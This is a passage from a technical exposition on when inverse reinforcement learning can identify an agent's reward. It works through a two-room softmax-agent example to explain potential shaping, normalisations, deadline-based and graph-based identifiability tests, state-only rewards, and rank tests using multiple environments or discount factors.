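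The first reward is the log of the policy. All its entries are negative, but the average reward of −0.50 per step cancels the entropy bonus, so the agent's average total is zero. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because anyone who has estimated the policy can get this reward by taking the log, and it always fits perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a recovered reward is the true one.

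The difference between any two rewards in the set is potential shaping, averaged over next states. For example, shaping the first row with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2 gives the second. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their Theorem 3.3 for rewards that also depend on the next state. Such rewards allow one more change, which they call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If "move" worked only half the time, for instance, a reward of 2 for arriving and 0 for failing would be the same to the agent as a reward of 1 either way.

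Rescaling the reward now changes the policy, and so does a fine for an action that an exactly optimal agent never takes. Doubling the reward while keeping λ = 1 would raise the 80 per cent to 94 per cent. A fine of 3 for leaving B would cut this agent's departures from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

Theorem 3.3 also holds for Boltzmann-rational policies because, as Skalse and Abate explain, two lists of Q-values have the same softmax exactly when they differ by a constant. For a given policy and temperature, the two models' consistent sets are either identical or have no reward in common. They are identical here because the agent's most likely action has the same probability in both rooms. If the agent stayed in B 95 per cent of the time, no reward would fit under both models.

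The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, so the log of the policy can be used there instead of the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every consistent reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies in that environment. For an agent in B, settling there is worth −0.45 under the first reward in the table and 1.55 under the second, while going to A and settling there is worth −3.22 and −1.22. Settling in B is better by 2.77 under both rewards. The difference need not be the same across rewards when the policy is exactly optimal, as the fine for leaving B showed.

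### The same result in economics

Economists had this result almost twenty years before Cao and colleagues. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed exactly what choices leave undetermined about payoffs in dynamic discrete choice models. As Kang restates the result, when the transitions and discount factor are fixed, two rewards give the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

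They also showed that choices don't reveal the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that, without restrictions on preferences, choice probabilities alone can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs. In the formula in Theorem 1, γ drops out when v is zero everywhere, so the log of the policy is a reward consistent with that policy for every discount factor. An agent with this reward behaves the same whether it is patient or ignores the future.

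Cao and colleagues point out that some well-known methods implicitly assume an agent that looks only at the current step. Maximum-entropy IRL often models the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the transition probabilities. This amounts to assuming that the value function is constant, as it would be for such an agent.

### When the temperature is unknown

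Theorem 1 also assumes that the temperature λ is known. If we multiply r, v and λ by the same positive number, the formula still holds for the same policy. For example, a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B at a temperature of 0.36 produces the same 80 per cent policy as a reward of 0 in A and 2.77 in B at a temperature of 1. So if one person goes to B 80 per cent of the time and another goes 62 per cent of the time, the first may care more about B or may just choose less randomly.

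Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in zero-sum games where both players follow softmax policies. They note that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game can make choices that look the same as those of an erratic player in a high-stakes game. In their model, the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They estimate the ratio of the weights to the temperature from the players' choices, then separate the two by assuming that the overall size of the weights is known. This works only if the features vary enough to determine the ratio and the players don't choose uniformly at random.

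The assumed size is a convention unless outside evidence supports it. If it is twice the true size, the estimated temperature and weights also double, but the relative importance of the features stays the same. Virk and colleagues checked this in a simulated game with 20 actions per player and eight features, using assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The error in the relative weights stayed low across that range.

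### Normalisations

Even when the observer knows λ and γ, they still have to choose one number for each state. A rule for choosing these numbers is called a normalisation. Each row below uses a different normalisation for the 80 per cent policy with λ = 1, and the rewards in every row fit that policy exactly.

| Rule | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" has reward 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
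| "Move" has reward 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The two rewards in each room average 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| The agent's average reward is 0 in A and 2.77 in B | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Least squares | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.78 |

The first two rows use an anchor action, the standard device in economics. In every state, the observer picks one action whose reward is known, usually zero. Kang shows how to derive the other rewards from these. Suppose "stay" is the anchor. Its Q-value in A is half of V(A), because staying has zero reward and leads back to A. By the softmax formula, this Q-value also equals V(A) + log 0.2. Setting the two expressions equal gives V(A) = 3.22, and the same steps in B give V(B) = 0.45. Theorem 1 then gives the two remaining rewards. In larger environments, finding the values requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

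Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still fit any softmax policy. Rawat and Rust warn that the same assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong forecasts, however well the model fits. Their warning matters more to anyone who wants the reward itself. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains why the anchor can be wrong in a dynamic model. In a one-off choice, only differences between the options matter, so setting one to zero loses nothing. In a dynamic model, giving "stay" a reward of zero in both rooms also assumes that the agent likes staying in A as much as staying in B. If the agent's true reward is 0 in A and 2.77 in B, this assumption is false, and the first row of the table shows the result.

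An anchor is most convincing when there is a reason to think its reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialised fiction and can give up on a story at any point. Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting to zero, and nothing more happens in the model once a reader has quit. This assumption is easier to defend than one about the pleasure of reading a particular episode. With this anchor, they could estimate what readers would do under other pricing schemes.

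Many problems have no such action, or the agent takes it so rarely that its probability is hard to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore replaces the anchor with a weighted average. The observer chooses weights μ(a | s) for the actions in each state and fixes the weighted average reward at some number g(s). Putting all the weight on one action is the same as using an anchor, and equal weights with g(s) = 0 give the third row of the table. Any such rule selects exactly one reward. To find it, the observer estimates the policy π, then treats μ as a policy and computes its Q-function for the reward log π(a | s) − g(s). The selected reward for each action is its Q-value minus the μ-average of the Q-values in that state, plus g(s). In the paper's experiments, this method remained accurate as the number of actions grew, while an earlier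 method that relied on an anchor got worse when the anchor was rare.

Using equal weights with an average of zero makes the strong assumption that every state is equally good on average before the agent acts. The observer can do better with a second set of data. Suppose a hospital has records of patients' outcomes under the same doctors whose decisions the observer is studying, and the outcomes measure what the doctors are trying to achieve. The average outcome in each state then gives g(s), with the doctors' policy as the weights. The fourth row applies this method to an agent whose true reward is 0 in A and 2.77 in B, and recovers that reward exactly. The observer needs only the average reward for each room rather than the reward for each action.

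Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that needs no outside knowledge of any reward. They choose the consistent reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the agent visits it in the long run. The agent in the example spends 80 per cent of its time in B, so rewards there count most. The rule always selects exactly one reward, and small errors in the estimated policy lead to small errors in that reward, which makes it a good target for statistical work. Belomestny and colleagues make clear that the rule picks a representative of the consistent set and does not remove the ambiguity. The 0.33 for staying in B in the last row can therefore be used to compare estimates, but it doesn't measure the agent's actual reward for staying there.

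## Testing whether one environment is enough to identify the reward

An observer who knows a softmax policy exactly still needs the value function, one number for each state, to identify the reward. The observer can fix these numbers by convention, using a normalisation, or can assume something about the reward, for instance that it doesn't depend on the action. Such an assumption rules out most value functions, and in some environments it leaves only one, up to an added constant. The observer can usually tell from the environment alone whether this is the case. The temperature is 1 in all the examples.

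### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

Two agents in the two-room building both go to B 80 per cent of the time, from either room. One gets a reward of 0 in A and 2.77 in B. The other's reward is the log of the policy, so it depends only on which button the agent presses. If both agents act forever, we can't distinguish them from any record of their choices.

Now suppose both agents know that they will make exactly ten choices and that nothing matters afterwards. They behave identically on the first nine choices. On the tenth, the agent that likes B would arrive there too late to collect anything, so it presses each button half the time, while the agent that likes certain buttons still presses its favourite 80 per cent of the time.

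At the last choice there is no future to consider, so the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is the difference between their immediate rewards. The choice before it depends on the same rewards plus the discounted value of being in each room for the last choice. Subtracting the last choice's log ratio from the earlier one gives the difference in value between the rooms, which determines everything except an added constant. This works only if the rewards are the same at both steps.

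*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which one environment is enough to identify the reward. It defines two levels of identifiability. An environment is weakly identifiable if any two rewards that produce the same behaviour also give all trajectories from the same starting state the same total reward, up to a constant. It is strongly identifiable if any two such rewards differ only by a constant across all states and actions.

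They prove that softmax behaviour always gives weak identifiability when the transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state. To see why, write the policy at step t as

log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γVₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ).

If we multiply this by γᵗ and add it up along a trajectory, the values cancel in pairs, as the potentials did in the proof that shaping is safe, leaving the trajectory's total reward minus the value of the starting state. The observer knows the left-hand side, and so knows every total up to a constant.

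With random transitions, the cancellation fails because Vₜ₊₁ is an average over next states. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can't influence where it goes, so it chooses its actions uniformly, just as it would with a constant reward. Its policy therefore can't be used to tell the two rewards apart, even though only the first gives higher totals to trajectories through the good state.

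### Testing with a graph

The observer needs enough different trajectories to work out individual rewards from the totals. Each total gives a linear equation in the unknown rewards. Without discounting, each coefficient is the number of times the trajectory takes a particular action in a particular state. A weakly identifiable environment is strongly identifiable when these equations have only one solution. Long horizons allow far too many trajectories to list, so Kim and colleagues restate the question as one about a graph.

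Their domain graph has a vertex for every pair of a state and an action, and an arrow from (s, a) to (s′, a′) if taking a in s can lead to s′. The two-room graph has four vertices, and (A, stay) has arrows to itself and to (A, move). A graph is strongly connected if it has a path from every vertex to every other. It is T₀-coverable if some possible starting vertex has a path of exactly T₀ steps to every vertex. It is aperiodic if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle.

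For a strongly connected domain graph, the main theorem has two halves:

- If the environment is weakly identifiable and the graph is T₀-coverable, the environment is strongly identifiable at every horizon T ≥ 2T₀.
- If the environment is strongly identifiable at any horizon, it is weakly identifiable and its graph is coverable.

A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, so the observer only has to look at the lengths of its cycles.

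An arrow from a vertex to itself is enough to pass the test, because it is a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay where it is. In the two-room building, the "stay" button provides such an arrow. One can reach all four vertices in exactly two steps, so the theorem guarantees identification at T = 4, which means five choices because the count starts from 0. The subtraction above needs only two choices, so five are more than necessary.

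Suppose instead that both buttons always take the agent to the other room, so every cycle has even length. The observer could add 1 to both rewards in A and subtract 2 from both rewards in B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the 1 added at each visit to A would cancel the discounted 2 subtracted at the next visit to B. The agent alternates between the rooms whatever it does, so its choices can show which button it prefers in each room but not which room it prefers.

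Kim and colleagues turn the theorem into two algorithms, both of which assume weak identifiability. The first, for strongly connected graphs, builds the domain graph and uses a 1977 method by Eric Denardo to find the greatest common divisor of all the cycle lengths. The test passes if this divisor is 1. Its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of arrows, which is 6,400 for a deterministic grid of 256 cells with five actions.

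The second algorithm works for any graph, but coverability is then only a sufficient condition for identifying the reward, so a negative result doesn't show that the reward can't be identified. The algorithm raises the matrix of transition probabilities between vertices to the power |V|², where |V| is the number of vertices, and checks that the rows for the starting vertices contain no zeros. This takes time of order |V|³ log |V| and memory of order |V|². For the same grid, |V| is 1,280, so squaring the matrix about 21 times is enough.

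### Deadlines with random transitions

Kim and colleagues left open how to check weak identifiability when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the values of the states. They assume the observer knows the terminal reward, which is the reward for the state the agent reaches after its last choice. The policy at the last choice then gives every reward in terms of v(s), the value of state s at that point, so only one unknown per state remains.

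Any fixed sequence of actions from the starting state gives one linear equation in these unknowns. The coefficient of v(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s during the sequence. An environment with n states has full action-rank if n of these equations are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. It has full access if the agent could be in any state when it makes its last choice. Together, the two conditions make the reward identifiable up to a constant. If the environment has full access but not full action-rank at the given horizon, the reward is not identifiable.

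Their example has three states, which we can call X, Y and Z. From X the agent can go to Y or Z, from Y only to X, and from Z only to Y. No state leads to itself, but there is a cycle of length 2 through Y and one of length 3 through Z and Y. With no discounting and seven choices, three of the possible paths are these:

| Path | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Visits to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Z Y X Z Y X | 3 | 2 | 2 |
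| X Y X Z Y X Y | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| X Y X Y X Y X | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The three rows are linearly independent, so the environment has full action-rank. With only four choices, the environment has full access but fails the rank condition. Every path of four states visits X exactly twice, so the observer could subtract 1 from the rewards in X and add 1 to all the others without changing any path's total reward. Five choices are enough to break this pattern.

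For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues also give horizons that are always long enough. If the starting state can lead to itself and every state is at most d steps away, d + 1 choices are enough, which is two for the two-room building. If the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R′ have no common factor, d + RR′ choices are enough, which gives the seven in the example. The same horizons work with random transitions if the actions in every state are varied enough to have as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. The uniformly random environment does not meet this condition, because all its actions share one distribution.

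Checking full action-rank directly means going through every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found a test that takes only polynomial time. They treat the value of each state at each step as an unknown alongside the rewards, and write down

r(s, a) − vₜ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′) = log πₜ(a | s)

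for every step t and every state the agent can be in at that step, with the value after the last step set to zero. They then replace the right-hand sides with zeros and solve. The solutions show every way to change the reward without changing the policy. The environment is strongly identifiable exactly when the only such change is adding the same number everywhere.

Shehab and colleagues tried this test on a 5-by-5 grid where an agent makes 15 choices among four actions. Each action worked 90 per cent of the time and otherwise moved the agent randomly or left it in place. The test involves 475 unknowns and at most 1,500 equations, while a search through action sequences would have to consider about 270 million sequences. The open grid was strongly identifiable from every starting cell. It was no longer strongly identifiable when they removed the transitions from a cell to itself, because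 every move then changes the colour of the agent's square if the grid is coloured like a chessboard.

Two other versions failed because the agent couldn't return to some cells. In one, the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced it up the left-hand column at the start. In both, the ambiguity was in the rewards for those cells. Cao and colleagues explain that if an agent leaves a state immediately and never comes back, adding a constant to all the rewards there doesn't affect its choices.

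### Why a deadline helps

This is consistent with the earlier result that the value function is completely free, because that result concerned an agent with no deadline, whose policy never changes. An agent with a deadline has a separate policy for each step, so the observer has many more equations for the same number of unknown rewards.

If the reward can also change from step to step, the extra equations come with extra unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that some reward will then fit any choice of value functions for the steps before the end. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general state and action spaces. Except in situations that never arise, the rewards that fit differ only by potential shaping, with a potential that can vary over time.

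When the reward function doesn't change over time, the deadline removes the ambiguity caused by shaping. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains after T steps instead of shrinking to zero, so it acts as a bonus for finishing in certain states and changes the agent's behaviour.

The observer therefore has to know the terminal reward. If it is unknown, subtracting Φ from it cancels the bonus and all the ambiguity returns. For example, if the agent that likes certain buttons also receives a terminal penalty of 2.77 for finishing in B, it will behave exactly like the agent that likes B, including on the last choice.

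A mistake about the deadline is just as damaging. Suppose the agent that likes B expects to go on forever, but the observer mistakes the end of the recording for the agent's deadline. The agent still goes to B with 80 per cent probability at its last recorded choice. The log of the policy is then the unique solution to the observer's equations, up to a constant, and the observer concludes that the agent only cares about buttons.

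Collecting enough data can also be a problem, because the observer needs the policy at every step. Cao and colleagues point out that this takes many separate trajectories, while one long trajectory would be enough for an agent without a deadline. In the two-room example, only the last choice in each trajectory distinguishes the two agents.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward doesn't depend on the action, no deadline is necessary. Under this restriction, the formula for consistent rewards has to give the same r(s) for every action. Setting the results for action a and a reference action a₀ equal gives

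log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′).

The immediate reward no longer appears in these equations, so any difference in how often the agent takes two actions must come from the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits the policy exactly when the equations have a solution v. The reward is identifiable up to a constant when that solution is also unique up to a constant.

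Uniqueness depends only on the transitions. Let ΔP_a be the transition matrix of action a minus that of a₀. Two solutions differ by a vector in the common kernel of these matrices, meaning that every ΔP_a maps it to zero. The test is whether this kernel contains only constant vectors. The observer can check this by stacking the matrices vertically and confirming that the result has rank n − 1. For the grid of 256 cells with five actions, the stacked matrix has 1,024 rows and must have rank 255. Kang states the same condition in terms of shaping, where only a constant potential may turn one state-only reward into another.

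In the two-room building, going to B instead of A changes the expected next value by v(B) − v(A) from either room. The kernel therefore contains only vectors with v(A) = v(B), and the environment passes. For the agent that chooses B 80 per cent of the time, both rooms give the equation

ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.5 (v(B) − v(A)),

so v(B) − v(A) = 2 ln 4, or about 2.77. The two rooms offer the same options, so the difference in value between them is entirely due to their rewards. Hence R(B) − R(A) = 2 ln 4 as well.

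The equations can also show when it is wrong to assume that the reward depends only on the state. If the agent chose B 80 per cent of the time from A but 95 per cent of the time from B, the first room would require a difference in value of 2.77 and the second 5.89, so no state-only reward would fit. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, here 4.33, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

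But a policy can fit the restriction even when the restriction is false. The agent that only likes certain buttons also chooses B 80 per cent of the time from both rooms, so the same calculation would give a unique but wrong answer, that its reward is 2.77 higher in B than in A. If someone then swapped the buttons in room A, the recovered reward would predict that the agent presses "stay" 80 per cent of the time, when it would press "move" that often.

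### A simpler condition and its correction

Before Cao and colleagues' work, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed a condition in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can check by looking only at which states lead to which. They wanted rewards that would still produce the right behaviour after the transitions changed, and proved that only rewards that depend on the state alone can do this for every possible change. Their condition, which they call decomposability, is that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

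Cao and colleagues object that this leaves the role of the actions unclear. An environment with a single action can satisfy the condition, but watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward. Several actions aren't always enough either. Suppose there is a third room, C, and both buttons in every room lead to C a quarter of the time. One button leads to A half the time and to B a quarter of the time, and the other leads to B half the time and to A a quarter of the time. All three rooms are linked, but the agent's choices depend only on the difference in value between A and B, so its reward in C could be anything.

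The corrected result adds the requirement that either the transitions are deterministic or every state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. Under this requirement, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked, a property that Cao and colleagues rename reward-decomposability. In the deterministic case, this is because each row of ΔP_a compares two linked states, so every vector in the kernel has to give them the same value.

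An environment can be aperiodic without all its states being linked. The one with states X, Y and Z is aperiodic, and an observer can identify rewards that depend on the action if the agent has enough choices before a deadline. But X isn't linked to Y or Z, because only Y leads to X and Y leads nowhere else. Without a deadline, the agent's only real choice is between Y and Z when it is in X. This gives the observer one number, which isn't enough to work out the two differences between the three rewards.

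The extra requirement is sufficient but not always necessary, so an environment that fails it may still pass the kernel test. Fu and colleagues report recovering the true reward in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions. Four actions can't provide 16 independent distributions, but the difference between two randomly drawn transition matrices almost always has rank 15, which is all the kernel test requires.

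Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different repair. They require P_π − I to have rank n − 1, where P_π is the transition matrix of the agent's policy. In their example, each of two states leads only to itself, and a third leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but the rank is only 1, so they conclude that the reward is not identifiable.

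This condition is unreliable because P_π averages over the actions. If the third state has three buttons that each lead to a different state, the environment passes the kernel test despite its low rank. A two-room building where every button leads to a random room has the rank that Zhang and colleagues require, but the agent's choices there reveal nothing about which room it prefers. The kernel test is correct in both cases because it keeps the actions separate.

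### Rewards built from a few features

Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a landmark. The polynomial-time test of Shehab and colleagues extends easily to this case. The test finds every change to the reward that leaves the policy the same, and the observer then keeps only the changes that are weighted sums of the features. The reward is identifiable exactly if no changes remain, and up to a constant if only constant changes remain.

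They tested this on the grid with the wall along the left-hand column, where general rewards aren't identifiable. The features were the distances to a burger joint and to a vehicle charging station, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The reward was identifiable for all four placements of the landmarks that they show. In three of them, the observer could recover it exactly. In the fourth, the observer could recover it only up to a constant, because the landmarks were in opposite corners. The two distances then add up to 8 in every cell, so the features can produce a constant reward.

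Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time, where some restriction is essential. One option is to assume that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finds the longest stretch that a single constant reward can explain, then repeats from there. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time.

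Minimizing the number of switches doesn't guarantee a unique reward within each stretch. The values at the start of one stretch serve as the terminal reward for the stretch before it, so if the last stretch is too short to determine its values, the rewards in all earlier stretches are also ambiguous.

In an experiment on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five switches, the algorithm found all the switches when it had the exact policy. It needed 8 million trajectories to do equally well from demonstrations. With 1 million it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. It never found more switches than there were, so a shortage of data made the reward look steadier than it was.

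The other option is to assume that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time step then has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. In their test, the agent was rewarded for being at home and for being at a water source, in a mixture that changed over time. The recovered features closely matched the true ones, but only after the researchers had aligned the two sets, because many sets of features span the same rewards.

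They then used the recovered reward to predict behaviour in new grids, scoring each prediction by its log-likelihood, where higher is better. In a grid with added walls, the recovered reward scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. Copying the old policy, which requires no inferred reward, scored −1.285. Two other IRL methods did worse than this, scoring −1.324 and −1.355.

A false restriction gives a unique but wrong reward whenever some reward of the assumed form fits the policy. Passing a test in the table below therefore means only that the reward is identifiable if the restriction is true.

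| Restriction on the reward | Test | What the observer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over time, with a known deadline and terminal reward; deterministic transitions | The domain graph is aperiodic (if strongly connected) | The reward up to a constant, if the horizon is long enough |
| The same, with random transitions | Full access and full action-rank, or the polynomial-time test | The reward up to a constant |
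| State-only, no deadline | The stacked matrices ΔP_a have rank n − 1 | The reward up to a constant |
| State-only, no deadline; deterministic transitions or enough independent actions | All states are linked | The reward up to a constant |
| Weighted sum of known features, constant over time, with a known deadline | No change to the reward that preserves the policy is a weighted sum of the features, except possibly a constant | The exact reward, or the reward up to a constant |
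| Few changes over time, with a known deadline | Backward search for the longest stretches that a constant reward can explain | The smallest number of switches; the rewards too if every stretch is long enough |
| Few unknown features, with a known deadline | No test for uniqueness; minimise the sum of singular values | One plausible set of features and weights |

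## Reducing the ambiguity with more environments, discount rates or kinds of data

The observer can often avoid the risk of a false restriction by collecting a second set of data about the same reward.

The two agents that go to B 80 per cent of the time when the discount factor is 0.5 and there is no deadline can be told apart if we also observe them with a discount factor of 0.25. One gets a reward of 0 in A and 2.77 in B. With the lower discount factor, it goes to B only 67 per cent of the time, because the reward for being in B comes one step later and now counts for less. The other agent's reward is the log of its policy, so it depends only on which button the agent presses. The agent gets this reward immediately, so it still presses the buttons with higher rewards 80 per cent of the time.

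A new discount factor or new transitions change the part of the gap between two Q-values that comes from future rewards, but not the part that comes from immediate rewards. This lets the observer separate the two parts.

### Two policies from one reward

Suppose two softmax agents share a reward and a temperature, but the first has discount factor γ and transitions P while the second has γ̃ and P̃. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives a formula for the reward from each policy. Setting the two formulas equal gives

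λ log(π(a | s)/π̃(a | s)) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side, so the only unknowns are the two value functions v and ṽ. If the equations have several solutions, the differences between them, w and w̃, satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a.

Constant functions always satisfy this, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if at least one of w and w̃ has to be constant, which makes the other constant too. They show in Theorem 2 that two agents in such a pair either have no reward in common or share a reward that is identifiable up to a constant.

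In the two-room example, any two different discount factors are enough. Let D = w(B) − w(A) and D̃ = w̃(B) − w̃(A). Subtracting the equation for staying in A from the one for staying in B gives (1 − γ)D = (1 − γ̃)D̃. Subtracting the equation for moving from A to B from the one for staying in A gives γD = γ̃D̃. Adding these two results gives D = D̃, and the second then becomes (γ − γ̃)D = 0. Since the discount factors differ, D is zero and w is constant.

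For the agent that likes B, the log odds of choosing B fall from ln 4 to ln 2 when the discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Because the agent behaves symmetrically in the two rooms, the equations reduce to v(B) − v(A) = (ln 4 − ln 2)/0.25 ≈ 2.77. For the agent that likes certain buttons, the log odds don't change, so the difference in value is zero. Theorem 1 then gives the correct reward for each agent, up to a constant.

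Rewiring room A would also work. The agent that likes B would then press "stay" there 80 per cent of the time, while the other agent would keep pressing "move".

### A rank test

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block contains I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side, where the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the two environments. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For a grid of 256 cells with five actions, the matrix has 1,280 rows and 512 columns and needs rank 511.

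The condition is necessary because Theorem 1 allows any value function. If the rank is lower, the equations above have a solution in which w is not constant. Adding w to one agent's value function and w̃ to the other's changes both formulas for the reward by the same amount, so the new reward fits both policies. The new reward differs from the old one by more than a constant, because only a constant w would change the reward by a constant.

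Each further agent adds n columns and another set of rows, so three agents need rank 3n − 1.

If only the discount factor varies, the equation for w and w̃ rearranges to w − w̃ = P_a(γ₁w − γ₂w̃) for every action. The expected value of γ₁w − γ₂w̃ is therefore the same for every action, so this function is in the common kernel from the test for state-only rewards. If the kernel contains only constants, w and w̃ must both be constant. So if one agent is enough to identify a state-only reward in an environment, two agents with any two different discount factors are enough to identify any reward there.

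This assumes that the observer knows both discount factors. Suppose the less patient agent that likes B really has a factor of 0.4, and so goes to B 75 per cent of the time, but the observer believes it is 0.25. The same division gives a difference in value of 1.11, and the observer attributes the rest of the behaviour to a liking for buttons. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study agents that share a reward but have unknown discount factors. They find that the consistent set is larger in this case, and they estimate the reward and the discount factors together.

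### What more agents can't reveal

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many agents the observer studies. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does. If the two-room building also had weather, the agent might get a bonus on every sunny day. It would collect the bonus under any policy, so an observer could never infer the bonus from its behaviour, even if the climate differed between buildings.

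Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of d known features can remove this ambiguity. The test then adds d columns for the features, which must be linearly independent. A rank of 2n + d means the reward is exactly identifiable. If the features can combine into a constant reward, the highest possible rank is 2n + d − 1, and reaching it means the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues checked these results in four kinds of environment:

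| Environment | What differed between agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 18 states, 5 actions | Transitions | Rank 35, as required, in all 100 trials |
| Grid of 100 cells, 4 actions | Chance of a random step (0.2 or 0.4), or only the discount factor | Reward recovered up to a constant either way |
| The same grid with wind, 400 states | Distribution of wind directions | Never identifiable; no improvement after four agents |
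| Investment by a firm, 400 states, 20 actions | Volatility of productivity (0.02 or 0.04) | Rank 552, where 799 was necessary |

In the last two environments, the wind and the firm's productivity are exogenous. Rolland and colleagues suspect that improvement in the windy grid stopped at four agents because of the number of wind directions. The rewards that remained possible still gave the right policy under other winds. In the investment model, they then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment. The rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. This required knowing the right three features, which a firm's accounts happen to report.

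### Small errors that grow

The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of the policies and transitions. In practice the observer estimates both, so a pair of environments can pass the test and still be useless for identifying the reward.

Suppose the second discount factor is 0.49 instead of 0.25. The agent that likes B then goes there 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent at a discount factor of 0.5. An observer who rounds this to 80 will conclude that the agent only cares about buttons. An observer who estimates it as 79 will divide the change in log odds by 0.01 and get a difference in value of 6.1, more than twice the true 2.77. With a second discount factor of 0.25, the agent goes to B 66.7 per cent of the time, and an observer who estimates this as 66 will get a difference in value of 2.89.

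Cao and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity with the singular values of the system of equations, which show how much the system stretches or shrinks different combinations of the unknowns. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the added constant, so they divide the largest by the second smallest. In the two rooms, this ratio is about 9 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, and about 249 for 0.5 and 0.49.

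Errors in the transitions can also make the test pass when it should fail. Two estimates of the same random transitions will almost always differ slightly, so a computer may find the required rank even if both agents acted in the same environment. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer version. Suppose that each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, which is the most that their difference can stretch any vector. The true environments pass if the second smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix satisfies

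σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where k is the number of actions. For the two rooms, this simplifies to σ > ε when the larger discount factor is 0.5. The second smallest singular value is 0.23 if the other factor is 0.25, and 0.009 if it is 0.49.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how different two environments are using principal angles, which generalize the angle between two planes. Each environment has a set of reward changes that can't be detected from its agent's policy. Two environments pass the rank test when their sets have only constants in common, but the sets may still be almost parallel. Since both sets contain the constants, the first principal angle is always zero. The second limits the error when the recovered reward is used in another environment. In the two-room example with a discount factor of 0.5,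 rewiring room A gives a second angle of 37 degrees. Making "move" fail once in a hundred attempts gives only 0.1 degrees, although this pair also passes the rank test.

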